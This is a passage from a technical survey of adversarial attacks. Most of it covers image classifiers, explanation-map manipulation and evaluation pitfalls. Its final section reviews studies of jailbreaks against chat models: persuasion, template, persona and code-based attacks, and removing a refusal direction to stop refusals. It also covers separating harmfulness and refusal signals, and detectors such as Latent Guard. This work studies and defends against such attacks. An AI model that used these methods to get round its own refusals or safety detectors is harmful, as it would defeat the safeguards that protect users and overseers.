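*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient masking had happened here, meaning that the defence made the gradient a poor guide for the attacker but didn't remove the adversarial examples. CrossMax does this partly by design. A different layer can supply the third-highest score at each step of the attack, so an attacker who follows the gradient keeps pushing on one layer only for another to replace it. The random noise makes the gradient even less reliable.

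Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues avoided the moving target by attacking the average of all the layers' scores, which varies smoothly with every layer's scores. This change reduced accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper reported accuracies near zero, but its attack had a bug, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each with a budget of 8/255, and each round measured its change from the previous round's altered picture instead of from the original. The total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After twenty rounds it could reach 160/255, which is large enough that the noise can overwhelm the picture.

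Zhang and Tramèr, another member of the team, acknowledged the mistake within days of Fort's report. The revised paper gives the smaller but still very large drops in accuracy.

Fort argues that a stronger version of the defence does better than the one Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues attacked, a simplified version based on a public demonstration. He attacked a version that used all 54 layers of ResNet152, keeping within the budget, and it classified more than 20% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. He calls this figure preliminary. It doesn't conflict with the 14%, which was for a different version, and it is less than half of the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan originally claimed.

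The new attack shows that a vote among layers is not robust against someone who targets all of them, because one small change to a picture can mislead enough layers at once to change the result. The separation between layers in the earlier experiments was therefore partly a product of the attacks, which targeted one layer and were not designed to disturb the others.

The earlier measurements still hold for an ordinary attack on the final output, which leaves most of the intermediate probes correct. A defender who knew that an attacker had ignored the intermediate layers could use those probes to recover the original class, but defenders rarely know this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also suggest treating disagreement between layers as a warning sign of an attack, though an attacker who targets all the layers can try to remove that disagreement.

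Fort found that attacks within the budget that defeat the stronger defence sometimes also change what people see. During a lecture, he showed the audience a picture of a house altered towards "road" and one of the sea altered towards "mountain". Most people chose the attacker's class from a short list of labels.

Two pictures and a restricted choice of answers aren't enough to establish how common this is. Still, it matters for experiments that try to recover the original class, because they assume the original label is correct. If fooling all the layers sometimes requires changing a picture's visible content, the original label may no longer be correct for those pictures.

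### Reading the last layer by distance

The final representation may also still contain information about the original class that the network's own readout doesn't use. One alternative readout stores a centre for each class, such as the average representation of its training images, and outputs the class whose centre is nearest.

In the invented malware detector, a distance readout can recover the original class after the first attack but not after the stronger one. Suppose the clean malicious file, (3, 2, 1), and the clean benign file, (2, 3.5, 1), are the centres of their classes. The first attack moved the malicious file just past the boundary, to (2.7, 2.4, 1), and the detector labelled it benign. This state is 0.5 from the malware centre and 1.3 from the benign one, so a distance readout would still label it malware. The stronger attack moved the state to (2, 3.2, 0.8), which is 1.6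 from the malware centre and 0.4 from the benign one, so both the detector and the distance readout would label it benign.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compared linear and distance readouts in ResNet-34 networks that classified CIFAR-10 images and had no adversarial training. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Accuracy collapsed at very small perturbation budgets with the linear readout but stayed high with the distance readout.

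The size of that gap is somewhat uncertain because the comparison uses only one type of attack, and gradient masking can make a single attack look weak. Wang also describes training both models, so their representations may differ as well as their readouts.

#### Why distance might be less sensitive

Wang's explanation compares how much an attack changes each class score in relation to the score's original size. Suppose the attack moves a representation h by Δh. For a linear readout with class weights w, ignoring the constant, the relative change is

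$$\frac{\|\Delta h\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|h\|\,|\cos\theta|}$$

where θ is the angle between h and w, and γ is the angle between Δh and w. If h is nearly at right angles to w, then cos θ is close to 0, and even a small displacement changes the score by a large proportion. The distance from h to a class centre μ changes by at most ‖Δh‖/‖h − μ‖ of its original value. This stays small as long as the displacement is much shorter than the distance to the centre.

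Right angles are common in practice. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Wang found an average angle of 66.8 degrees between a representation and the weights of the correct class, and 90.0 degrees for the wrong classes. In a ResNet-50 trained with a distance readout, the corresponding average angles between representations and class centres were 74.3 and 101.3 degrees.

Wang proves that the linear score is at least as sensitive whenever |cos γ| is no smaller than |cos θ| divided by the sine of the angle to the class centre. With the average angles for the correct class, the threshold is 0.394/0.963, or about 0.41, so the linear score is more sensitive to any displacement within about 66 degrees of the class weights. For a typical wrong class, the threshold is close to 0, so almost any displacement meets it.

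However, the relative change in a single score is a poor guide to whether the decision flips. Adding 100 to every class's score would make all the relative changes tiny without changing any decision. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual scores and leaves open how they affect the overall prediction.

There is also a more basic problem. With one centre per class, a distance readout makes its decisions in the same way as a linear one. To choose between classes A and B, it can compare the squared distances to their centres:

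$$\|h-\mu_B\|^2 - \|h-\mu_A\|^2 = 2(\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot h + \|\mu_B\|^2 - \|\mu_A\|^2$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, so the boundary between two classes is flat and the earlier margin bound applies to it exactly. If a distance readout is harder to fool on the same representations, it must be because its boundaries are in better places.

In the malware detector, for example, the original readout puts the boundary close to the malicious file, so an attacker only has to move the state by about 0.33. A distance readout puts the boundary halfway between the two centres, which raises the minimum movement needed to 0.90. The benign file becomes slightly easier to flip, since its distance from the boundary falls from 1 to 0.90. There can be good reasons for a trained linear readout's boundary to be off-centre, for example if one class varies more than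 the other, so moving it may reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

#### Networks that already have adversarial training

Wang also tested whether a new readout could improve some of the most robust existing image classifiers. Wang kept the pretrained networks frozen, so any gain came from the readout and its extra training on attacked images. The readout was more complicated than a plain comparison with class centres because it combined long-term centres for each class with temporary ones. It calculated the temporary centres by grouping the current batch of images according to the old linear readout's predictions.

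This hybrid readout raised accuracy under attack in all eleven comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where one network improved from 58.0% to 63.6%, although its accuracy on clean images fell from 85.3% to 82.8%. The strongest CIFAR-10 network improved from 74.1% to 76.4%. The smallest gain, on CIFAR-100, amounts to about ten images, because Wang tested on 2,500 of the 10,000 available.

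The hybrid is also hard to attack properly, for much the same reason as CrossMax. A tiny change to an image can move it into another group, which abruptly changes the temporary centres and makes the gradient unreliable. Wang found that an earlier version, which used only temporary centres, only seemed robust, since attacks on the old linear readout also worked against the new one.

For the final results, Wang therefore attacked the old readout and a smoothed copy of the hybrid, added an attack that doesn't use gradients, and reported the lowest accuracy. This tests the hybrid much more carefully than a standard attack alone, but the history of the layer vote is still a good reason to want someone else to try attacking it.

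If the gains hold up, the old readout was missing some usable information about the correct class, but the amount is modest. On ImageNet, for example, the hybrid raised the top-ranked network's accuracy under attack from 58.3% to 60.6%. Its accuracy on clean images was 78.0%, so attacks still lowered it by about 17 percentage points. A better readout might recover some of that loss, but Wang's tests don't show how much.

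The plain distance readout improved one CIFAR-100 network by 4.6 points, although Wang reports this for only one type of attack. It failed on the ImageNet network, which Wang attributes to the much larger number of classes. A readout that responds less to small differences has more trouble telling 1,000 classes apart when many of them are similar.

A breakdown of the hybrid on the same ImageNet network shows how much depended on its other parts:

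| Readout | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear readout | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full hybrid, compared by distance | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Hybrid centres, compared by weighted sums | 73.1% | 55.3% |
| Distance comparison without the other hybrid parts | 76.5% | 55.1% |

Distance comparison on its own did worse than the original readout, both with and without an attack. The hybrid centres also did worse when Wang replaced the distances with weighted sums. Only combining the hybrid centres with distance comparison helped, so the result doesn't support a general rule that distance readouts are more robust than linear ones.

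## Attacks on decisions and explanations as separate targets

Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a digit's concept scores while the predicted digit stayed the same. Attackers can also change an attribution map without changing the class, or flip the class while leaving the map almost unchanged. One input of either kind proves that the map or the decision can change with little or no change in the other. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the attacker searched for an input with that property. To estimate the frequency, researchers have to attack only the class and then check how much the map changed.

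An attribution map also leaves out most of the internal state. Class activation mapping (CAM), a common method, reduces the 100,352 activations in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 to a map of 49 numbers. An attack could preserve all 49 numbers and still change the activations a lot, so these experiments are better evidence about explanations than about representations.

### A wrong class with the original map

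Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack with two aims. The network must assign the altered image to a class that the attacker chose, and the image's attribution map must match a map that the attacker chose, usually that of the clean image. The attack minimises

$$\ell_{\text{class}}(x') + \lambda\,\|g(x') - m_t\|^2$$

The first term is small when the network confidently predicts the chosen class. In the second term, g(x′) is the altered image's map, m_t is the chosen map, and λ sets the weight given to matching them. As in PGD, no pixel may change by more than the budget.

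They ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images against four explanation methods. Gradient saliency is the simple saliency map, computed here from the class probability. CAM multiplies late activations by the class's readout weights. RTS trains a second network to predict the map, and MASK searches for a small region whose replacement with noise makes the predicted class much less likely. These are the results for ResNet-50, where map distance is the average difference per pixel from the clean image's map, on a scale from 0 to 1:

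| Explanation method | Attacks that reached the chosen class | Map distance, ordinary PGD | Map distance, attack with both aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The second aim hardly reduced the success rate. It was also at least 96% on DenseNet-169, a much deeper network.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the overlap between highlighted regions as the area two maps share divided by the total area they cover. For MASK, the overlap with the clean map was 0.21 after PGD and 0.65 after the new attack. For RTS, it rose from 0.29 to 0.93. Two regions of equal size with an overlap of 0.65 share about 79% of their area, so the MASK maps were similar but far from identical. On a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, the overlap was above 0.62 for all four methods.

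The attacker can also choose a map unrelated to the image. When Zhang and colleagues aimed for a random patch, the attack still reached the chosen class at least 99% of the time. The CAM maps were at a distance of 0.04 from the random patch and 0.50 from the clean map. Gradient saliency was harder to steer, with maps at a distance of 0.10 from the patch and 0.16 from the clean map.

CAM's arithmetic helps explain how an attack can change a classifier's decision while preserving its explanation. Apart from a constant, a class's score is proportional to the sum of its map over all positions. Suppose an image has four regions, and the map is (4, 1, 1, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 1, 1) for "ball". "Dog" wins by 6 to 4. An attack changes the "ball" map to (8, 2, 2, 0), so "ball" wins by 12 to 6. If the software rescales each map for display, the new "ball" map looks exactly like the original "dog"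 map, so an analyst can see where the evidence is but can't tell from its location which class it supports.

Matching one kind of map doesn't usually preserve the others. When the attack preserved gradient saliency, the CAMs still moved by 0.24, slightly more than under ordinary PGD. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest checking several kinds of map together, though they note that an attacker could add all of them to the objective.

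### A patch that the map doesn't highlight

Zhang and colleagues' attack may change every pixel, so there's no independent way to tell which region a correct map should highlight. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, solved this problem by restricting the attack to a square patch in one corner, which covers about 8.2% of the picture. The attacker can change the patch by any amount, but because the rest of the picture stays the same, the patch must be the cause if the class flips.

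They used Grad-CAM, a variant of CAM that weights activations by gradients, and added a penalty for any part of the heatmap that falls inside the patch. A uniform heatmap would have 8.2% of its total inside the patch.

| Network | Patch | Chosen class reached | Share of heatmap inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG19 | Hidden | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100% | 61.9% |
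| ResNet-34 | Hidden | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Hidden | 93.6% | 5.3% |

Hiding the patch from Grad-CAM made the attack succeed less often, especially on VGG19, but most attacks still worked. The heatmaps were computed for the attacker's class, so they should have highlighted the patch. They probably failed because each late activation depends on a large part of the image, so the patch can create evidence that Grad-CAM displays elsewhere.

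A different method, which covers small areas of the picture in turn and records how much the score falls, still partly revealed the hidden patch. On another set of photographs, the patch's share of the resulting map fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, which was still nearly four times what it would be if the map were spread evenly across the picture.

Grad-CAM clearly revealed the ordinary patches, which were not designed to control the explanation. The result was different for PGD at 8/255 over the whole image, which was not designed to do so either. Subramanya and colleagues compared heatmaps for the original class before and after the PGD attack and found an overlap of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the heatmap to locate the object failed for 67.7% of attacked images and 66.7% of clean ones.

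This looks very different from the overlap of 0.21 that Zhang and colleagues measured for MASK after ordinary PGD. But MASK explains whichever class the network currently predicts, while Subramanya and colleagues always explained the original class. The evidence for a dog can stay where the dog is even after the network classifies the picture as a ball. How often explanations survive an ordinary attack therefore depends on which class they explain. It also depends on the explanation method, as in the firmware study's comparison of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

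### Changing the explanation but not the class

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked explanations without changing the predicted class. They tested three explanation methods (simple gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) on 512 ImageNet images. One version of the attack reduced the importance of the 1,000 pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the centre of the importance map as far as possible. In one picture, the attack moved the most important region from a lorry to the cloud above it, and the network still classified the picture as a lorry.

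Random noise also had a large effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 out of 255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. That overlap is well above the roughly 2% expected by chance in a picture of about 50,000 pixels, but low for a harmless change. The measure exaggerates the visible difference, because noise mostly shifted importance between nearby pixels and left the overall shape of the maps similar.

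An analyst who relies on explanation maps can therefore miss an attack or suspect one that didn't happen. Subramanya and colleagues' hidden patches flipped the class without being highlighted in the map, so an ordinary-looking map doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct. A large change in which pixels the map ranks as most important may come from noise, so it doesn't prove that someone attacked the input.

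Explanations that use training examples have the same weakness. Influence functions estimate which training images affected a prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues applied them to a network that tells roses from sunflowers, then attacked the test images at a budget of 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower image, the network became more confident in the sunflower label, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

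Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, controlled both the map and the output more tightly. They tried to reproduce the map of a different picture while keeping the network's whole output nearly constant, not just the winning class. They tested six explanation methods on a VGG-16 network, with 100 images for each. No image changed class, and the output probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001. In one example, a picture of a dog produced the map of a cat picture. In another, the map spelled out a message saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

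### Why gradients can change where the output is flat

A gradient measures a function's slope, and two points at the same height can have completely different slopes. Suppose a tiny network has two pixels as input and outputs the larger one. It can compute this as

$$S(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

At (1, 1.001), the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (0, 1), so the map attributes the output entirely to the second pixel. At (1.001, 1), the output is the same, but the gradient is (1, 0), so the map attributes it entirely to the first. A change of 0.001 in each pixel reverses the map without changing the output.

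The gradient jumps because the function has a kink where the two pixels are equal. Networks that replace negative activations with zero have a huge number of such kinks. For smooth functions, Ghorbani and colleagues use the approximation

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measures curvature. An attacker who wants to change the map looks for a δ along which the slope changes quickly. If the score itself stays level in that direction, the class can stay the same.

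Ghorbani and colleagues use a single weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function to illustrate how fragility grows with the number of pixels. But in that model, an attack changes every pixel's importance by the same proportion, so their maps, which are normalised to a fixed total, wouldn't change. The normalised map can change only if the model has at least two units that respond to different combinations of pixels, as in the two-pixel network, where one unit can switch on or off independently of the other.

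Dombrowski and colleagues turned the geometric explanation into a bound. They replaced each kink with a smooth curve called softplus, whose parameter β sets how sharp the bend is. For two inputs with the same output, the change in the normalised gradient is at most

$$\beta\,C\,d$$

where C depends on the network's weights and d is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output. That surface can be strongly curved, so d can be much larger than the straight-line distance between two nearly identical pictures.

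A smaller β makes the explanation harder to change. If the two-pixel network uses softplus with β = 1, the gradients at the two points are both about (0.50, 0.50). Dombrowski and colleagues used this as a defence by calculating the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network, which recovered the original maps after an attack. The smoothed explanations were also harder to manipulate when attacked directly.

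Explanations can also be changed separately from decisions because real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which can be treated as a surface within it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with freely chosen slopes at right angles to the surface. For example, if the second of two pixels is always 0 in real data, the functions x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ give the same outputs on that data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). A developer could therefore retrain a model to produce misleading explanation maps without changing its answers on ordinary data. The function x₁ + 100x₂ is also much easier to attack than x₁, since raising the second pixel by 0.01 raises its output by 1.

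### Putting robustness and stability on one scale

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compared the two properties in classifiers of phishing websites and network traffic. Most of its results come from random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. These models have no layers of activations, so these results are relevant to explanations but can't show whether internal representations stay stable.

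Their robustness index is the classifier's average accuracy as the attack budget grows from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. For explanations, they used SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. If D(ε) is the average change in these shares at budget ε, the stability index is

$$1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{D(\varepsilon)}{D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

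XGBoost got these scores:

| Data | Robustness, ZOO attack | Robustness, Square Attack | Explanation stability, ZOO attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring the effect. A decision tree's output is constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so most of these estimates are zero and the attack moves almost at random. As a result, the model seems to have very robust predictions and very unstable explanations under ZOO. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that make the classifier do worse, works much better. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 0.98 as an artefact of a failed attack. Like Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment, the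 comparison mainly shows that near-random noise can change an explanation without changing the decision.

The low stability scores are also easy to misread. Because the index divides every change by the largest one, it measures how early the explanation changes but doesn't measure how much. If the change grows steadily with the budget, the score is 0.5, whether the change is trivial or enormous. If the change reaches its maximum at the smallest budget tested, the score is about 0.056, assuming the same method of numerical integration as for the robustness index. This matches XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021. A robustness of 0.98 therefore can't be compared with a stability of 0.06, even though both lie between 0 and 1.

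On the phishing data, XGBoost's stability was also low under Square Attack, at 0.117, so the failure of ZOO doesn't explain the early change there. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because random forests scored higher than XGBoost on all four datasets under ZOO but on only two under Square Attack.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) also treats the two kinds of attack separately, using phishing data. When an attack was designed to change the explanation but keep the label, the model's built-in explanations changed less than those from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input. This stability applies only to the explanations and doesn't make the model's decisions harder to flip.

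### Does training for stable explanations protect decisions?

A linear classifier is a clear counterexample to the idea that stable gradient maps are enough. Its gradient is the same for every input, so its gradient map is perfectly stable. But small changes to many pixels can still add up and flip the class, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, without changing the gradient at all. In general, for small changes,

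$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Training a network to have stable gradients reduces H, which shrinks the second term. The first term can still be large enough to flip the class unless training also makes the gradient small compared with the margin.

Dombrowski and colleagues' defence makes the explanations much more stable but leaves the classifier itself unchanged, so every attack that changes the predicted class works as well as before.

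Subramanya and colleagues attacked GAIN, a network trained with outlines of the objects so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps would highlight the right regions. The hidden patch made the network predict the attacker's chosen class 94.7% of the time, with only 3.2% of the heatmap inside the patch. GAIN was trained to produce accurate heatmaps, which isn't the same as stable ones, and the study didn't compare it with the same network trained without the outlines. Still, better explanations on clean images didn't prevent the attack.

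The best argument for a link comes from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black picture. Its attributions always sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that a large change in the prediction requires a large change in the map. They treat the clean image as the baseline, but the argument also works with a fixed one. If the attributions aᵢ explain the lead m of one class over another, then

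$$|m(x') - m(x)| \le \sum_i |a_i(x') - a_i(x)|$$

If training could guarantee that the right-hand side stays below the original lead for every x′ within the budget, no attack within that budget could make the second class overtake the first.

A map that only looks stable doesn't provide this guarantee. Suppose the baseline has a lead of 0, and an image's positive attributions add up to 20 and its negative ones to −19, for a lead of 1. The attacker has to change the total by just over 1, which is less than 3% of the 39 units of attribution in the map. Normalising the map can hide the change completely. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the bound may be too loose to stop an attack.

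The empirical evidence for a link is mostly indirect. Ghorbani and colleagues cite 2017 work, including a study by Ross and Doshi-Velez, in which networks with more robust predictions were also easier to interpret. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large input gradients, which acts directly on the first term of the approximation. But a network that is easier to interpret doesn't necessarily have more stable explanations, and even if making predictions robust helps explanations, making explanations robust needn't help predictions.

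Rajhans and Khawarev found that in a small neural network for phishing data, the features with the largest gradients also had the least stable attributions. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that most damages the explanation with the one that most damages the prediction in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and report that the two can be perpendicular. These findings are compatible because two directions can use the same features equally and still be perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, so the angles suggest that the two weaknesses are largely separate but don't show any special opposition between them.

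The direct test would be to train a network for stable attribution maps and then measure its accuracy under a strong attack, but none of these experiments did this. Rajhans and Khawarev came close to the reverse test when they retrained XGBoost on attacked phishing data. Its robustness under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, but they don't report how stable its explanations were after retraining.

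Zhang and colleagues trained RTS with nearly the opposite goal, to produce different maps for clean images and for copies altered by their own attack. The retrained version responded more strongly when noise caused a misclassification, and the attack could no longer make its maps resemble the clean ones. Its maps for clean images hardly changed. The training made wrong decisions easier to notice with this one explanation method, but it left the classifier unchanged and just as easy to fool.

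## Language models whose internal judgement and answer come apart

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It computes an internal state for every token at every layer. A mostly linear readout turns the last layer's state at the last token into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If a prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, comparing the scores for "positive" and "negative" turns the model into an ordinary classifier. A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses.

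A language model's answer can't change unless the state that feeds the readout changes, as in an image classifier. But a language model has many other states, at earlier layers and earlier tokens, and some of them may still contain the right label.

### Correct labels in the middle layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts with up to 40 worked examples. In the main test, the examples' labels were wrong in a consistent way. For example, every positive review might be labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets covering tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and identifying topics.

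They read a label from a middle layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's own final readout to that layer's state. Unlike a probe, the logit lens gives the right label only when the state already encodes that label along a direction the readout uses.

Accuracy was similar in the early layers whether the prompt's examples were right or wrong, then diverged sharply between the two. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With wrong examples, accuracy then fell, and answers read after layer 16 were more accurate than the full model's answers on all but one dataset.

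Halawi and colleagues also removed late components by setting their outputs to zero. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feedforward blocks process each token's state separately. These are the average accuracies in three of the models:

| Model | Right examples, full model | Wrong examples, full model | Without late attention heads | Without late feedforward blocks | Without late layers |
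|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads restored almost as much accuracy as removing the late layers entirely, but still only a little over a third of what was lost because of the wrong examples. In GPT-NeoX, the differences are within the margin of error.

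A more precise test suggests that five heads in GPT-J contribute to the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples. The researchers used a toy task to find these heads, which attend strongly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Removing them narrowed the gap by an average of 38.9% across the 14 collections, while removing five random heads barely changed it.

When every example in a prompt swaps the labels, the full model may not be making a mistake by giving the swapped label, since the user may well want it. However, the middle layers also did better than the full model when the example labels were random or half correct, and those prompts don't define a consistent new task.

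Another test replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", and the middle layers did no better than chance, so they seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of the label words. This suggests that the middle layers give the usual label because the model hasn't yet combined the new text with the examples. That is a weaker claim than saying the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

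### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from a chat model's internal states can stop it from refusing harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this direction mostly represents the refusal itself, although researchers had often assumed that it represented harmfulness.

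Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where it ends. The researchers compared the model's internal state at the last token of the request with its state at the last of these fixed tokens. Both states can draw on the whole request. When the researchers left out the fixed tokens, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

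At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over harmful requests that it refused, and separately over harmless requests that it answered. These two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so comparing their averages can't show which of the two the states reflect. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the states for these cases were mostly closer to the average for requests with the same harmfulness. At the end of the fixed tokens, they were closer to the average for requests where the model made the same decision to answer or refuse.

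Zhao and colleagues then defined one direction at each position:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}$$

Here, each μ is an average state. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction to the states of harmless requests can make a model refuse them, so refusals alone can't show what each direction represents. The researchers therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin.

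Adding the harmfulness direction shifted the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. This is good causal evidence that the two directions have different effects, although it comes from a narrow task with two permitted answers.

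To study jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues gave each prompt a harmfulness score. The score is the cosine similarity between the prompt's state and the harmful average, minus its similarity to the harmless average, averaged over all layers. With two of the three types of jailbreak, the refusal signal typically became negative while the harmfulness score often stayed positive. With the third type, which relies on persuasion, the harmfulness score sometimes became negative.

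They used the same score as a detector, Latent Guard, which flags any request with a positive score. This table gives its accuracy, with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests, in brackets:

| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, adversarial suffix | 100% (100%) | 91.0% (99.2%) | 100% (97.8%) |
| Successful jailbreaks, persuasion | 41.6% (0%) | 65.0% (6.8%) | 75.0% (17.8%) |
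| Successful jailbreaks, prompt template | 100% (76.0%) | 100% (50.0%) | 53.5% (91.4%) |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9% (45.5%) | 59.3% (37.3%) | 54.6% (59.4%) |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100% (84.4%) | 78.5% (50.0%) | 91.6% (50.0%) |

The first four rows contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on all four. The last row shows that Latent Guard wrongly flagged at most 21.5% of the harmless requests, so its high detection rates don't come from flagging everything.

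The failures are equally important to the claim that a model's internal judgement can differ from its answer. When Qwen2 answered a plain harmful request, its harmfulness score was on the harmless side of zero almost half the time, so the score and the answer agreed and were both wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the best threshold, and a different one might classify some of these requests correctly.

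### Jailbreaks that weaken the harmfulness signal

An earlier study was less reassuring. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models. They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between a model's average internal states for harmful and harmless questions. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly reduced the states' cosine similarity with this direction.

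Part of the disagreement probably comes from where each team measured. Ball and colleagues took their direction from the token that marks the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that the models mostly encode refusal. The models would normally refuse the harmful questions and answer the harmless ones, so the difference between the average representations of the two groups at that token could easily reflect refusal.

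Because of this problem, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but they didn't disappear. Together with the persuasion results, this makes it unlikely that harmfulness signals always survive a jailbreak.

The size of the reduction also didn't clearly predict success. One jailbreak worked on 96.9% of harmful requests to Qwen1.5 14B but lowered the signal relatively little. Ball and colleagues therefore suggest that weakening this signal may not be the only way for a jailbreak to succeed.

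### Newer models

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of chat models. The separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27.

At layer 27, a persona-based attack suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, and a code-based attack suppressed both. A rewording attack suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. The model still complied, so a high score on this refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

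Chua and colleagues also report that the harmfulness signal returns while the model writes a harmful answer, even if the prompt didn't activate it, and they interpret this as the model recognising what it is producing. The effect was weaker for the code-based attack. However, they found the direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may only detect harmful text in the answer so far. The signal could still be useful, but it is weak evidence that the model makes a separate judgement of harm and answers anyway.

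Their more practical experiment trained models to activate both directions on harmful inputs, in prompts and in answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 15.7%. The code-based attack still worked 29% of the time, which makes sense if there was little harmfulness signal to strengthen. They didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

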